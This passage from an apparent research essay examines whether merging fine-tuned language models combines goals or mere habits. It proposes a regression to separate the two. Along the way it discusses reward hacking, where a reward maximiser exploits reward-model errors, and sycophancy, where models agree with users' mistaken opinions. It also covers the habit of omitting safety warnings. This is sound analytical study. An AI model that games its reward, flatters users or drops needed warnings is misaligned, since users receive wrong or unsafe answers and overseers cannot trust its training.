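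### Habits instead of goals

All of this assumes that the parent models have goals to merge. They may not maximise the rewards they were trained on, in which case merging them would combine habits rather than goals. Reward hacking and misgeneralisation support this objection in different ways. A parent that hacks its reward may still maximise it. In *Merge and Guide*, for instance, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models matched human judgements on only about 74% and 73% of test pairs respectively, so a perfect maximiser would exploit many errors. A parent that misgeneralises stops maximising its reward on new prompts.

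Some behaviour may not involve a goal. Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* traced the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinions to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Weakening the main direction in that matrix made the models agree less often, and strengthening it made them sycophantic. Arithmetic on weights can therefore strengthen or weaken a habit without using a reward.

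The product rule of Shi and colleagues still holds for the parents' *implicit* rewards, whatever rewards they trained on, so the merger is well defined even if both parents learned the wrong thing. This answers only part of the objection, because the implicit rewards include habits such as leaving out warnings.

A researcher could measure how much of this gets through. For an ideal parent, the implicit reward equals the training reward plus a constant for each prompt. Write the difference for a real parent as e, so that r̂₁ = r₁ + e₁ and r̂₂ = r₂ + e₂, and fit

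r̂_merged = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + c(x) + residual.

In an exact merger of the parents, each b equals the corresponding a, so habits get the same share as goals. If the b's are smaller, merging filters out some of the habits. The *WARM* results give a reason to hope for this, but averaging could equally filter out goals that only one parent has.

The regression can separate the goal of brevity from the habit of omitting warnings only if it includes prompts where the two lead to different answers. For example, the shortest good answer to "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" is a warning.
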